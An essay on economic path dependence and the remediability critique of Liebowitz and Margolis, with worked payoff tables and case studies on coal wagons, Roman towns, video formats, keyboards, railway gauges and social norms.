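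Williamson also distinguished private ordering, in which people arrange a remedy among themselves, from public ordering, in which the state arranges it. In 2000 David complained that Liebowitz and Margolis had borrowed Williamson's test without this distinction. The distinction matters because the two methods can differ greatly in cost. Millions of drivers could hardly sign contracts to change sides of the road, but a government can set a date for all of them to switch. David accepts that a state remedy may cost more than it is worth, but points out that it could still be feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis define a remedy as "some feasible arrangement", which on its face includes laws. If so, a loss that no private party could fix may still be remediable.

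### The argument in three steps

The remediability critique can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An inferior outcome is a failure only if it is remediable.
2. Where a remediable loss exists, someone can profit by fixing it.
3. Remediable losses therefore seldom last.

The case for premise 2 is that people who know they would benefit from an improvement should be willing to pay for it. Liebowitz and Margolis accordingly describe an inefficiency as a "profit opportunity" for anyone who can move people to the better option and keep part of the gain. Their example is the version of Arthur's model in which everyone has the same tastes. Technique A pays 10 to each of the first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. Technique B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 each time, to 7, 10 and 13. The first person to arrive takes A, because 10 is more than 4, and everybody after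 that has even more reason to do the same. Yet a hundred adopters would receive 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B. (In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis gave the second figure as 2,090, which is the total for 110 adopters, but B comes out ahead either way.)

If somebody owned B, perhaps through a patent, they could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. An owner of A could try the same but would have less to gain, so they could not afford to bid as much.

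Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a third-degree loss would also require an odd distribution of knowledge, in which somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from knowing it, while the adopters see only their own immediate payoffs. If nobody knows how B's payoffs will grow, the loss is second-degree at most. If everybody knows, Liebowitz and Margolis expect everybody to choose B.

They are too confident about what happens when everybody knows the payoffs. Suppose, as they do at this point, that each adopter's payoff depends on how many people end up using the same technique. If people choose without seeing one another's choices, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing A, because a lone user of B would get only 4. Each person can know the whole table and still choose A because they expect the others to.

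Premise 2 also depends on how much of the gain a private party can keep. Suppose a new standard would be worth 30 to each of 100 firms, and organising the change would cost 1,000. The firms would gain 3,000 in total, for a net social gain of 2,000. But if most firms could use the standard without paying the organiser, and the organiser collected an average of only 5 per firm, it would take in 500 and lose 500. Nobody would then have a financial reason to organise the change, despite the net social gain.

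| Is there a net social gain from changing? | Someone can profit privately by changing it | Nobody can profit privately by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A failure, but somebody has a reason to correct it | A failure that can last |
| No | Not a failure, though somebody may profit from a change that costs others more | Not a failure, and nobody has a financial reason to change it |

Under premise 1, the present state is not a failure if changing it would bring no net social gain, however poor it looks beside an ideal. If a change would bring both a social gain and a private profit, somebody who notices the profit should eventually make it. A failure can therefore last only where a change would bring a social gain but no private profit. In this sense, only lock-ins that nobody could profitably fix count as failures. "Profitably" must mean private profit here, because a loss that could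 not be fixed at a net social gain would not be remediable.

The table also helps assess a complaint that David made in 2000. He argued that if all the people involved know they would gain from a move, even after paying every cost of organising it, rational people would already have moved. Third-degree cases would then be "as scarce as hens' teeth" by definition, and their scarcity would be no evidence about markets. David is right about cases where the people involved could organise the move themselves and share the gain. But if the remedy might be a law, or if the costs and benefits fall on different people, a loss can be remediable and still persist among rational people.

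Premise 2 amounts to the claim that lasting failures of this kind are rare, and Liebowitz and Margolis make that claim mainly about markets. In their 1998 entry, they are less confident about religion, government and law. Nobody owns an alternative form of government that they could sell at a profit. The subjects of a despot might gladly pay for a better system, but they cannot write a contract that binds the despot to take the money and leave. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that poor arrangements may last a long time where people cannot make voluntary, enforceable exchanges.

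### Does the test excuse too much?

David accused Liebowitz and Margolis, as well as McCloskey, of circular reasoning. The charge applies to the inference that fixing a loss would not have paid because the loss has lasted. If every lasting loss counts as proof that the remedy cost too much, no evidence could reveal a market failure. Lewin describes the critics' view that if a remediable loss exists, it is hard to see why no entrepreneur has removed it, and that an outsider may have overlooked some of the costs.

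Liebowitz and Margolis can reply that they claim only that such failures are rare, and that they end their article by calling the question empirical. This is a good defence of premise 1, which only states what would count as a failure. But it doesn't justify inferring from an arrangement's survival that replacing it would not have been worthwhile. That conclusion needs a separate estimate of the gains and costs.

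A broader worry is that every existing state of affairs will count as efficient. Lewin finds this worry in the work of David, Puffert and the economist E. J. Mishan. If ignorance, distrust and the difficulty of getting people together all count as costs, whatever people have not changed was, in some sense, too costly to change. Liebowitz and Margolis come close to accepting this when they say that switching to a better video format is not worthwhile if the only obstacle is the expense of arranging the switch. They deny thinking that the world is optimal and say they only want critics to produce a feasible alternative in each case.

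Their reply works as long as "feasible" includes changing the rules that make a remedy expensive. For example, a law that requires every owner's consent to a change makes the change expensive, and repealing the law might make it cheap. In a footnote, Liebowitz and Margolis mention Williamson's suggestion that governments sometimes deliberately make an arrangement costly to alter, so that the parties to a political bargain cannot easily back out. In that case, a reformer has to count the value of the bargain as well as the cost of undoing it. Someone still has to make that comparison, because the arrangement's survival does not settle it.

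### Who has to prove what

David's argument about the burden of proof grew out of an exchange with McCloskey, who wanted to know how large any losses from lock-in were. David had cited $300 billion as the likely cost of repairing the millennium bug, the flaw in old software that recorded years with only two digits. McCloskey thought this was small for the world economy and small compared with what India might gain by adopting American methods in everything from education to electronics. David answered that few economists would call the sum trivial, since it was about as much as all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade.

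He also objected to being the only one asked for numbers. Measuring how far an economy has fallen short of its best path requires a model of that path, which nobody has ever observed. The sceptics had not built such a model either, so they had no better basis for saying losses were small than he had for saying they were large. Since increasing returns remove any presumption in the market's favour, he thought the burden of proof was theirs.

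Lewin compares the dispute to choosing a null hypothesis in a statistical test. One can assume that an outcome is efficient, or that it is inefficient, until someone proves otherwise, and because proof is hard to find, the starting assumption usually stands. Because state action is coercive, Lewin puts the burden of proof on those who want the state to intervene, much as criminal courts put it on the prosecution. In his account, Liebowitz and Margolis never claimed that outcomes are optimal, only that nobody had proved a remediable failure.

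Lewin has the stronger argument about policy decisions. A government that wants to make every typist learn a new keyboard should first show that the change is worthwhile. But Liebowitz and Margolis claim that failures are rare, and a lack of proven failures does not establish this. Lewin's presumption also helps little when the state's own rules hold the existing arrangement in place, since keeping those rules is coercive too.

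### The cost of patching a bad choice

Before people replace a bad standard, they usually patch it, train staff to work around it and build extra equipment to make up for its faults. David calls this path-constrained melioration, meaning improvement within the limits set by earlier choices. He objects that the remediability test, applied at one date after another, never includes the total cost of these improvements.

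Suppose a company saves 5 by buying the worse of two systems, then has to spend 20 on repairs in each of the next four decades. Replacing the system would cost 100 at any time. That is more than the total remaining repair bill, which is 80 at most, so replacement is never worthwhile and the system always passes the test. Yet the company will have spent 80 to save 5. Each repair may even look like a success, because it is a sensible investment once the system is in place. In David's view, the millennium bug was unusual only because firms put off the work for so long that the costs came all at once and everyone could see them.

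Liebowitz and Margolis partly answer this. Their definition includes remedies that were available in the past, so the company made a third-degree error if it could have foreseen the repairs when it bought the system. If it could not, the repairs are a real loss but nobody's failure. That seems right as a judgement of the company, but it is less satisfactory as guidance for the next company, which needs to know how much a hasty choice can end up costing, whether or not anyone was to blame for the earlier loss.

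In his 2000 paper, David concluded that governments should sometimes try to delay a market's commitment to one standard until more is known, rather than pick a winner themselves. He accepted that waiting has drawbacks. Lewin replied that officials would need to know what information was coming and when they had enough of it, and that their intervention could itself be the accident that locks in a worse standard. This objection is serious for new technologies, where nobody knows much about the alternatives. It is weaker where the alternatives are known and people are only waiting for trial results.

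### Policy and explanation

Puffert thinks the test is useful for deciding what a government should do about an inferior outcome, but much less useful for understanding such outcomes in general. A historical accident can have large and lasting effects on an economy whether or not anyone could have corrected it at a reasonable cost. The three degrees also leave out who wins and loses. The owners of two equally good formats care very much which becomes the standard, even if consumers do not.

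David objected that the degrees describe outcomes rather than the processes that lead to them. For example, in the version of Arthur's model with identical adopters, technique A wins whatever order people arrive in, so the result is not path dependent by David's and Arthur's definition. Liebowitz and Margolis concede this in a footnote, but still use the example to discuss third-degree path dependence because it "illustrates lock-in very well".

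They reply that first- and second-degree cases are mostly ordinary durability, which economists have always understood. Existing economics can explain why a firm keeps an old machine when running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Lewin adds that they never said path dependence was interesting only when it was inefficient. Lewin's reading is rather generous, since they wrote that its importance "would appear to reside in the third-degree form". Puffert seems to be right, because a historian explaining today's most common railway gauge needs to know about Stephenson and the coal tramways, whether or not changing the gauge would now pay.

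### Britain's coal wagons

The small wagons that carried coal on British railways come close to being a good test case, which requires separate estimates of the social gain and the private profit. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" and blamed their continued use on the tracks, terminals and sidings that Britain had built to suit them. Many of the wagons belonged to coal mines rather than to the railways, and they stayed in use until the middle of the century.

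Economic historians disagree about how wasteful the small coal wagons were. According to Puffert, Van Vleck argued in the late 1990s that they suited customers who wanted small deliveries and saved them the expense of carting coal by road from larger wagons. Liebowitz and Margolis found this convincing and cited it against the whole idea of costly lock-in. Scott then presented evidence that few customers had benefited from small deliveries, and that most of the trouble came from antiquated brakes, poor lubrication, bad repair and scattered ownership. He estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The social rate of return, which is the yearly return on the investment counting everyone's gains and costs, would have been about 24 percent.

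Van Vleck estimated smaller savings than Scott, largely because she took the existing regulations and ownership as given. Scott allowed both to change, and much of the gain depended on that. The two historians were therefore answering different questions. Together, their figures suggest that new wagons would have achieved little alone but a lot if the rules had also changed.

The railways did not make the change themselves because it would have been unprofitable. They would have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone, so replacing them gradually meant bearing costs long before seeing benefits. Nineteenth-century regulations, which had protected collieries against mistreatment by the railways, also obliged the railways either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Compensation is mostly a transfer from society's point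 of view, but it was a cost to the railways and helped make the change unprofitable for them. The wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War, and a remedy then followed quickly.

This looks very much like a lasting failure of the kind that should be rare if premise 2 is true. Puffert hesitates to call it third-degree because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the regulations and the ownership. For a rough calculation, suppose the new wagons and equipment cost 100 and lasted twenty years. A return of 24 percent then means savings of about 24 a year, which at an interest rate of 5 percent would be worth about 300 at the outset. Subtracting the 100 spent on equipment leaves a gain of about 200, so reforming the rules would have had to cost twice as much as the equipment to cancel it. That would be a very high cost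 for legislation, though it is possible, since the reform would have meant a fight with the colliery owners.

Nationalisation does not settle the matter, because governments nationalise industries for many reasons, and its total cost is a poor guide to the cost of a narrower reform. It shows, however, that a change of rules could achieve what private bargaining had not. Defenders of markets can fairly point out that the government imposed the regulations, but the railways would have faced the problem of replacing most of the wagons at once even without them. Puffert attributes the delay to both institutional and market failure.

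### French and British towns after Rome

Towns can also end up in the wrong place. Michaels and Rauch (2013), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, compared what happened to Roman towns in France and Britain after the Western Roman Empire collapsed. The towns had been similar in size and organisation. In Britain the last legions left around 410, and from about 450 to 600 there were no functioning towns. Many of the Roman towns in France survived under the Franks. When towns returned to Britain, people could choose their sites more or less afresh.

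Michaels and Rauch describe the choice with a simple model. One of two possible sites has a natural advantage, such as a navigable river, which adds θ<sub>F</sub> to what each person produces there. Being in an existing town adds θ<sub>T</sub>. From time to time the natural advantage moves to the other site, perhaps because people find better ways to travel by water. Suppose θ<sub>F</sub> is 2 and θ<sub>T</sub> is 3. Someone in a town that has lost its natural advantage gets 3 by staying and 2 by moving alone to the better site, so everyone stays, although they would each get 5 if the whole town moved. Only a disaster that destroys the town frees people to settle in the better place. If θ<sub>F</sub> were larger than θ<sub>T</sub>, people would move without a disaster.

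To test which case fits, they divided the Roman territory into one-kilometre squares and recorded which were within five kilometres of a later town. Between 700 and 1700, a French square with a Roman town was roughly 20 to 40 times as likely to be near a later town as one without. In Britain it was only about 7 to 13 times as likely. Today, 16 of France's 20 largest cities are near Roman town sites, compared with only 3 of Britain's.

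Michaels and Rauch checked whether the Romans had chosen more durable sites in France. They used the locations of Iron Age settlements to predict where the Romans would build, and repeated the comparison with the predicted sites. The gap was similar in size on average, but it was estimated less precisely and was statistically significant in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Towns in the two countries were also about equally likely to stay in place between the Iron Age and the Roman period, and between the Middle Ages and the Industrial Revolution, so it is unlikely that British towns were just more mobile in general.

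The Roman sites seem to have become worse places for towns. Roman towns depended on roads, which the army used in all weathers, but in the Middle Ages better boats made access to the sea more valuable. Medieval towns in Britain were about two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to have such access, directly or by navigable river, while in France there was little change. Dijon and Chartres, for example, stayed on rivers that ships could not use. In 1700, 42 percent of France's urban population lived without good access to the coast, compared with 13 percent of Britain's. In both countries, towns with such access in 1200 grew faster over the following five or six centuries. In the published version of the study, Michaels and Rauch (2018) conclude that history had trapped many French towns in suboptimal locations.

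This is strong evidence of path dependence, and good evidence that it caused losses, but it doesn't show that the losses were remediable. The Romans could not have foreseen medieval shipping, so their original choice was at worst a second-degree error. A third-degree failure would require that people could later have moved a town for less than the move was worth. The model cannot show this, because it assumes that moving costs nothing and leaves out the walls, churches and houses a town would have had to abandon. The comparison with Britain cannot show it either, because Britain got its better sites through the collapse of its whole urban economy, which nobody would have recommended as a remedy.

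Some of the French towns had alternative sites with better access to the coast less than 25 kilometres away. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the owner of a better site has a reason to attract the first settlers with low rents, and can make the money back when others follow. If landowners near Dijon or Chartres tried this, they did not succeed in moving the town. Perhaps the cost was too high, or perhaps they could not expect to keep enough of the gain. Bishops may also have helped keep towns where they were. French towns that had a bishop in the fourth century were much more likely to survive to the present day, while those without one survived at about the same rate as towns in Britain. Some historians think the bishops provided services that kept people and trade in the old Roman sites when little else did.

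Some towns in both countries dug and maintained canals at great expense instead of moving to the water. Among towns that had no access to the coast in the Middle Ages, those with a canal grew faster in the long run. David would count at least part of this expense as a cost of the location for the French towns that had stayed on Roman sites, although to the people who paid for a canal it was a good investment.

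## Who profits from replacing a bad standard

Replacing a bad standard usually costs money before anyone benefits. Early users of the new standard have few others to use it with, and most of the gains go to people who join later. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ordinary markets have ways to pay early users and recover the money from later ones. Arthur deliberately left these mechanisms out of his 1983 model.

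Liebowitz and Margolis's main example is a landowner who can attract the first firms by charging low rents, building roads for them, or paying them to come. Without such offers, every firm would rather wait for others to settle first. The first firm to settle can also collect the later rents itself by buying the land around its first plant. Owners of the site that will eventually create more wealth can offer larger inducements, so Liebowitz and Margolis expect that site to win even if its owners are somewhat worse at collecting rents.

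For a standard, the equivalent of land is a patent, a copyright, an industrial design or control of an essential part. A sponsor is a party that owns a standard and so can invest in its adoption and recover the investment later. Sponsors can sell below cost at first, train users, or sign up manufacturers and dealers. Someone who sees the merits of a neglected technique can become its sponsor by buying the rights while they are cheap.

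### What a sponsor could earn in Arthur's second table

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the payoffs for identical adopters that Liebowitz and Margolis used as their example. Suppose now each newcomer's payoff depends only on how many people chose the same technique earlier. Without a sponsor, newcomers who consider only the present payoff all choose technique A.

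The last column below shows what a sponsor of B would have to pay each group of ten newcomers, or could charge them, if everyone chose B from the start. A would then have no users, and choosing it would still yield 10.

| Adopters | A's payoff, if all before chose A | B's payoff, if all before chose B | Sponsor of B pays (−) or can charge (+) the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 4 | −60 |
| 11–20 | 11 | 7 | −30 |
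| 21–30 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 31–40 | 13 | 13 | +30 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 16 | +60 |
| 51–60 | 15 | 19 | +90 |
| 61–70 | 16 | 22 | +120 |
| 71–80 | 17 | 25 | +150 |
| 81–90 | 18 | 28 | +180 |
| 91–100 | 19 | 31 | +210 |
| Total for 100 adopters | 1,450 | 1,750 | +750 |

The first ten newcomers each need an extra 6 to choose B, which costs the sponsor 60. B is then worth 7 to each adopter, so the next ten need 3 each, or another 30. The following ten get 10 either way, so a token payment would win them. From the 31st adopter on, B is worth more than the alternative, and the sponsor can charge for the difference. The sponsor recovers the 90 from adopters 31 to 50 and makes a profit of 750 on the last fifty.

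Later adopters would pay up to 840 in all, and the sponsor could cover the subsidies by collecting only a ninth of that. But if nobody owns B, nobody pays the 90, because later adopters would get the benefit for free, and the group as a whole misses out on a gain of 300.

If A also has an owner, B's owner should still win the bidding, but only by passing most of the benefit on to users.

In this example the sponsor's profit is larger than the social gain. With 100 adopters, B is worth 300 more in total than A, yet a sponsor facing no rival owner could earn 750. This is because the sponsor only has to beat A as it is with no users, when it is worth 10 to each adopter, whereas A's value would have risen to 19 if people had adopted it. A sponsor may therefore profit from introducing B even when A would have been better. In a market of 60, the sponsor would make 90 from B, which yields 690 in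 total, against 750 from A. The totals are equal at 70 adopters, at 910 each (Liebowitz and Margolis put the crossover at fifty), and A is ahead in any smaller market.

The same problem arises if A has a head start. Suppose A's existing users keep it, and the market still ends at 100 adopters.

| Users of A when B's sponsor starts | Subsidies | Later charges | Sponsor's profit | Extra total payoff if the rest choose B, not A |
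|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 840 | 750 | 300 |
| 10 | 120 | 570 | 450 | 90 |
| 20 | 150 | 350 | 200 | −80 |
| 30 | 180 | 180 | 0 | −210 |

With 20 people already using A, the remaining 80 would do better to continue with it, but a sponsor could still make 200 by winning them over to B. In this example, ownership corrects the original error but can also create a new one.

The economists Katz and Shapiro reached related results in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986). If neither of two technologies has a sponsor, the one that is better today, like A, has the advantage. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better tomorrow, like B, has the advantage. If only one has a sponsor, it may win even though it is inferior. The case for relying on owners is therefore strongest when the old standard and its challenger both have owners.

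Even then, a rival can make a worthwhile change unprofitable. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, model price competition between two firms when one is considering a new technology. Adopting it disrupts production at first, and the firm needs buyers in order to learn how to use it well. Suppose the firms start out equal, the technology would be worth 100 to the adopter once learned, and the disruption costs 50. Suppose also that the rival would gain a lasting advantage worth 60 if it could keep the adopter from ever learning. The rival would then offer up to 60 in discounts to keep the buyers, and the adopter would have to match them. That would leave the adopter 40 to cover a cost of 50, so it would not adopt. Adoption would still have brought a social gain of 50, because the discounts would have gone to buyers. Pérez and Ponce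 find that such firms may reject technologies that would benefit everyone, or prefer less valuable ones that pay off sooner.

### Sponsors of video recorders and keyboards

In home video, a sponsor overcame a rival's head start. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. JVC and its parent company, Matsushita, approached RCA as a possible American partner for VHS. RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game, which meant three hours of tape. Six weeks later, Matsushita had a working machine that recorded for four hours. RCA put it on sale in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith, which sold Sony's machines under its own name, cut its price to $996. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979.

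Liebowitz and Margolis attribute the switch partly to ownership, since both camps spent heavily on their formats, expecting to profit later. This is persuasive, but Sony's lead came early, when most eventual buyers had not yet chosen. The case is closer to the row of the table where A has 10 users than to the row where it has 30. Suppliers can also avoid such a contest by agreeing on a format beforehand, as Puffert notes they did for compact discs and DVDs.

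A sponsor can use the same methods to entrench an existing standard. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Remington sold typing courses as well as typewriters, and by 1891 it claimed that more than 100,000 of its QWERTY machines were in use. This partly answers Puffert's question about whether manufacturers trained typists, since at least Remington did, and its keyboard became the standard. If rivals without such courses had to rely on independent schools, Remington's training would have widened its lead however good or bad its layout was.

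Dvorak's layout also had an owner, at least while his patent lasted. He could have charged manufacturers a royalty and spent some of the money on training typists, much as the sponsor of B does in the table. His failure is therefore stronger evidence for Liebowitz and Margolis's argument than the failure of an unowned layout would be. Typists in most of the trials took so long to regain their old speed that switching probably offered too little benefit for him to charge for.

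### Platforms in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher decides which option is better, which removes the main difficulty with the keyboard. *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested experimentally whether people get stuck on an inferior platform, where a platform is a place or system in which different kinds of user meet. Standard theory allows this, because everyone using the inferior platform is also an equilibrium.

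Each market had four people, two of each kind, like buyers and sellers. They chose between platforms A and B at the same time, and each person did better when their platform had more people of the other kind and fewer of their own. In one version, after paying their platform's fee, everyone earned 9 if all four chose A and 7 if all four chose B. Anyone alone on a platform earned 1. In another version, B was the better platform.

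In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, each market lasted fifteen periods. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first five, and people could choose either for the last ten. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, summarized the results. Eighty people took part, and every market settled on the superior platform. When the superior platform opened second and had the higher fee, it took four periods to reach 90 percent of the market. When it opened first, the inferior platform attracted some people for only two periods. Hossain and Morgan counted sixty such markets and wrote that "somehow, the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem."

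*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) repeated the experiment with 108 students at a Norwegian business school, using the original software and instructions. The 48 students who played with the original payoffs behaved much like the participants in the first experiment. In the last of their three markets, the superior platform had an average share of 97 percent.

The other 60 students played the same games with one payoff raised in each version. A player received this payoff for being on the inferior platform with both people of the other kind and no competitor of their own kind. In the version where A was better, it rose from 8 to 19 after the fee. Such a position should not last, since the absent competitor earns only 1 and would do better by joining the inferior platform too. The change also did not alter anyone's best response to the others' choices. Yet the superior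 platform's average share in the last market fell to 36 percent.

Heggedal and Helland's data fit a simple explanation, that people repeat choices that have paid them well before. Someone who had once earned 19 on the inferior platform had a reason to go back, even though everyone would have earned more by settling on the other one. Another possible explanation was that the raised payoff had made the inferior platform a safer choice for people unsure what others would do. But by their measure this was true in only one of the two versions, and coordination broke down in both.

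Students were also less likely to choose the superior platform if the inferior one had opened first, giving it an initial monopoly. The difference was 11 percentage points with the raised payoff and 9 points with the original payoffs, though the 9-point estimate is less certain.

Heggedal and Helland point out that these failures were not lock-in. The students kept switching platforms instead of settling on the inferior one. In the last market, 27 percent of them changed their choice from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. The experiment still shows that such groups don't always find the better platform.

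Later experiments also had mixed results. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that when one platform was better for everybody, markets moved to it even where theory allowed the two to coexist. Heggedal and Helland note an exception in the same data: in markets where the inferior platform was the safer choice, the better one's share stayed at around 50 to 60 percent. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016) tested a model in which switching is irreversible and people know only their own preferences. Participants readily followed others who had switched, but were more reluctant to go first than the theory predicts. A sponsor's early subsidies are meant to overcome that reluctance.

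No platform in the original experiment or its replication had an owner who could subsidise anyone, so the successes came without the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis consider most important. The task was otherwise much easier than changing a real standard. Four people knew all the payoffs, could try either platform in the next period, and lost little by guessing wrong once. A typist who spends a hundred hours learning a new keyboard cannot get that time back if nobody else adopts it.

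### Railway gauges

Railway gauge is a larger test of the premise, and one without a sponsor, since nobody owned any of the gauges. Puffert traces the variety of gauges to engineers trying to improve on Stephenson's. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too narrow for the more powerful engines they wanted, and many new regions chose broader track. Better locomotive design soon removed much of the broader track's advantage. In the 1860s, narrow track became attractive because it could follow sharp curves through rugged country and needed fewer bridges and tunnels. Most early builders planned for local traffic and did not expect their lines to join a continental network.

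By the 1870s, North America had six track gauges in widespread use. Goods travelling between regions had to cross a break of gauge, where the wheels of one line would not fit the track of the next. Once demand for long-distance transport grew, the railways quickly adopted a common standard without needing an owner of the gauge to organise the change. Some companies had joined lines in several regions into single systems, so the firm that paid for the conversion also received the savings from through traffic. Independent railways also cooperated, because there were few enough of them to negotiate and each could charge for the extra traffic.

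The railways adopted a common gauge without looking for the best one. According to Puffert, wherever countries have resolved such differences, they have chosen one of the earliest gauges. Even engineers who would prefer a broader gauge than Stephenson's do not think the improvement would repay the cost of converting, so keeping his gauge is not a failure by the remediability test.

Elsewhere the differences lasted much longer. Australia ended up with three regional standards and India with two in extensive use. Both made substantial progress toward a common gauge only about a century after the problem arose, not long before Puffert wrote. Each gauge had spread over a large area before the value of a common one became apparent, and every additional mile of track raised the cost of conversion.

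Spain's rail gauge differs from France's, and the break at the border became more expensive as Spain's economy became more integrated with the rest of the European Union. Puffert reports that an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion ruled out a change. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the change would have had to save about $250 million a year indefinitely to be worthwhile. It might have saved less, in which case keeping the old gauge was reasonable. But some of the savings would have gone to exporters and to railways across the border, so a Spanish railway might have found conversion unprofitable even if it was worthwhile overall. Only an estimate of the total savings could distinguish these cases.

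Puffert blames the costly variety of railway gauges on limited foresight, not market failure. That seems right about how the variety arose. Whether market failure explains its persistence in India and Australia is harder to judge, because that depends on the benefits of converting as well as the cost.

### When somebody can profit from the change

A worthwhile fix is most likely to attract someone who profits from it when people know which option is better, someone owns that option, its users can be reached together, and the owner can charge for the benefit. North America's railways switched to a common gauge that nobody owned because the companies were large, few and able to collect the gains themselves. Switching without an owner is harder when users are small and numerous.

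People often don't know at the start which technology will prove better. Puffert observes that technique A could win in Arthur's table just because adopters and suppliers both expect it to remain better. Nobody would then pay the 90, even if B had an owner. Sometimes the uncertainty never goes away, because only the winner gets developed. Arthur cited engineering studies from the 1970s to suggest that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars if they had received as much attention. Liebowitz and Margolis object that such claims can't be proved or disproved, because nobody knows what a century of work on the alternative would have taught us. An investor in 1900 would have faced the same difficulty.

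Creating an owner also creates problems. Arthur concluded that giving people who explore a new technology a right to compensation from later users would be only partly effective. Latecomers can get around a right that covers one precise design by making a slightly different one, while a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, discourages others from exploring the field. The sponsor in the table has neither problem, because B is a single thing that nobody can imitate or improve.

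Getting users to switch together can be hard even when they are neighbours. Puffert cites a study by Cowan and Gunby of farmers who could replace some of their pesticide with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field kills the insects, so all the farms in an area have to change at once. When there are many farms, the effort of persuading everyone often prevents the change. A seller of insects could offer the first farmer a discount, but it would be wasted if the farmer next door kept spraying. Foresight does not always help either, since Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

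Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* took Hossain and Morgan's result as a reason to abandon the theory of lock-in, but made an exception for societies stuck with an inefficient language. The exception is sensible because nobody owns a language. Even if everyone agreed that another language was simpler, someone who paid the first speakers to learn it could not charge later generations for using it.

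## Whether harmful social norms get corrected

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow as long as most others follow it and think that everyone should. Like a language, it has no owner who could pay early adopters and recover the money later. Norms are therefore the hard case for the remediability critique, and its proponents mostly do not extend it that far. Liebowitz and Margolis, who found no good evidence of harmful lock-in in private markets, wrote in 1998 that "less is known" about other settings. They point out that people may not recognise a social institution as something they could choose. Politicians, and lawyers with new theories, only partly fill the role that entrepreneurs play in markets.

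Norms often outlast their reasons. David gives the example of the handshake, which supposedly began as a way to show strangers that one was unarmed. Following the philosopher David Lewis, he explains its persistence by precedent. People who cannot discuss a problem look for a solution that stands out, and whatever they did last time stands out. Each repetition then gives them more reason to expect the same again. Handshakes do no great harm, but precedent could equally sustain a norm that everyone would rather drop.

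### Why a better norm can fail to spread

Suppose the people of a village meet in random pairs, and each follows either an old norm or a new one. If both follow the old norm, they get 4 each. If both follow the new one, they get 5 each. If they differ, the person following the old norm gets 3 and the person following the new one gets 0.

When a share *p* of the village follows the new norm, someone who keeps the old one can expect 4(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 4 − *p*. Someone who follows the new norm can expect 5*p*. The new norm therefore pays only when

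5*p* > 4 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

| Share following the new norm | Payoff from the old norm | Payoff from the new norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| One third | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| One half | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Two thirds | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Three quarters | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Everyone | 3 | 5 |

The first person to change loses 4, and someone who changes when a third of the village already has still loses 2. No owner has a reason to compensate them. But if all the villagers agreed to change on the same day and trusted one another to do it, nobody would need compensation. The cost of the remedy depends almost entirely on how hard that agreement is to reach.

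Villages might also escape by chance if enough people broke the old norm at once. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied models in which people usually choose the action with the highest payoff given how others have behaved, but occasionally deviate at random. They proved that, when deviations are very rare, a society choosing between two norms like these spends nearly all its time at the one that takes more deviations to dislodge. This norm also has the higher expected payoff for a person when others are equally likely to follow either. In the example it is the old norm, which has a payoff of 3.5 when the village is evenly split, against 2.5 for the new one.

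In a village of thirty where each person has a one in ten chance of deviating in any round, the ten deviations needed to bring the new norm to its tipping point would occur about once in 2,200 rounds. The old norm would need twenty deviations to reach its tipping point, which would occur about once in nine trillion rounds.

These results give the remediability critique some support, because chance would favour the new norm in the long run if it were a large enough improvement, giving each member of a pair more than 7 instead of 5. But the change may take too long to matter. With a payoff of 8, at least 14 of the thirty villagers would still have to deviate at once, which would happen about once in three million rounds.

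Imitation between groups can work much faster. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models people who deal mainly with their own group but sometimes copy successful neighbours. Suppose people in a village with the new norm get a payoff of 5, while those in the next village, which has the old norm, get 4. Some of the poorer villagers copy the richer ones and adopt the new norm, but hardly anyone copies in the other direction. If enough people switch, their village passes its tipping point too, and the next village can copy it. The norm that is better for the group can then take over even where chance deviations inside a single village would favour the old one.

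This is the nearest thing to market competition between norms, and it needs no owner. But one village has to change first, and people elsewhere have to notice that its members are better off and attribute this to the change in norm. The political scientist Gerry Mackie describes "belief traps", in which testing a belief is too risky for anyone to try. He cites groups in Nigeria who believed that a baby would die if its head touched the mother's clitoris during birth. Few parents there would have taken that risk to test the belief.

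### Changing a norm in the laboratory

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) created norms among 1,020 students in California and then made those norms harmful. They divided the students into 54 societies, most with twenty members. In each period, the computer paired people at random and each chose blue or green. If their choices differed, both paid a penalty, which was higher for the person whose colour fewer people were choosing. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, people's payoffs changed until everyone would earn more from green.

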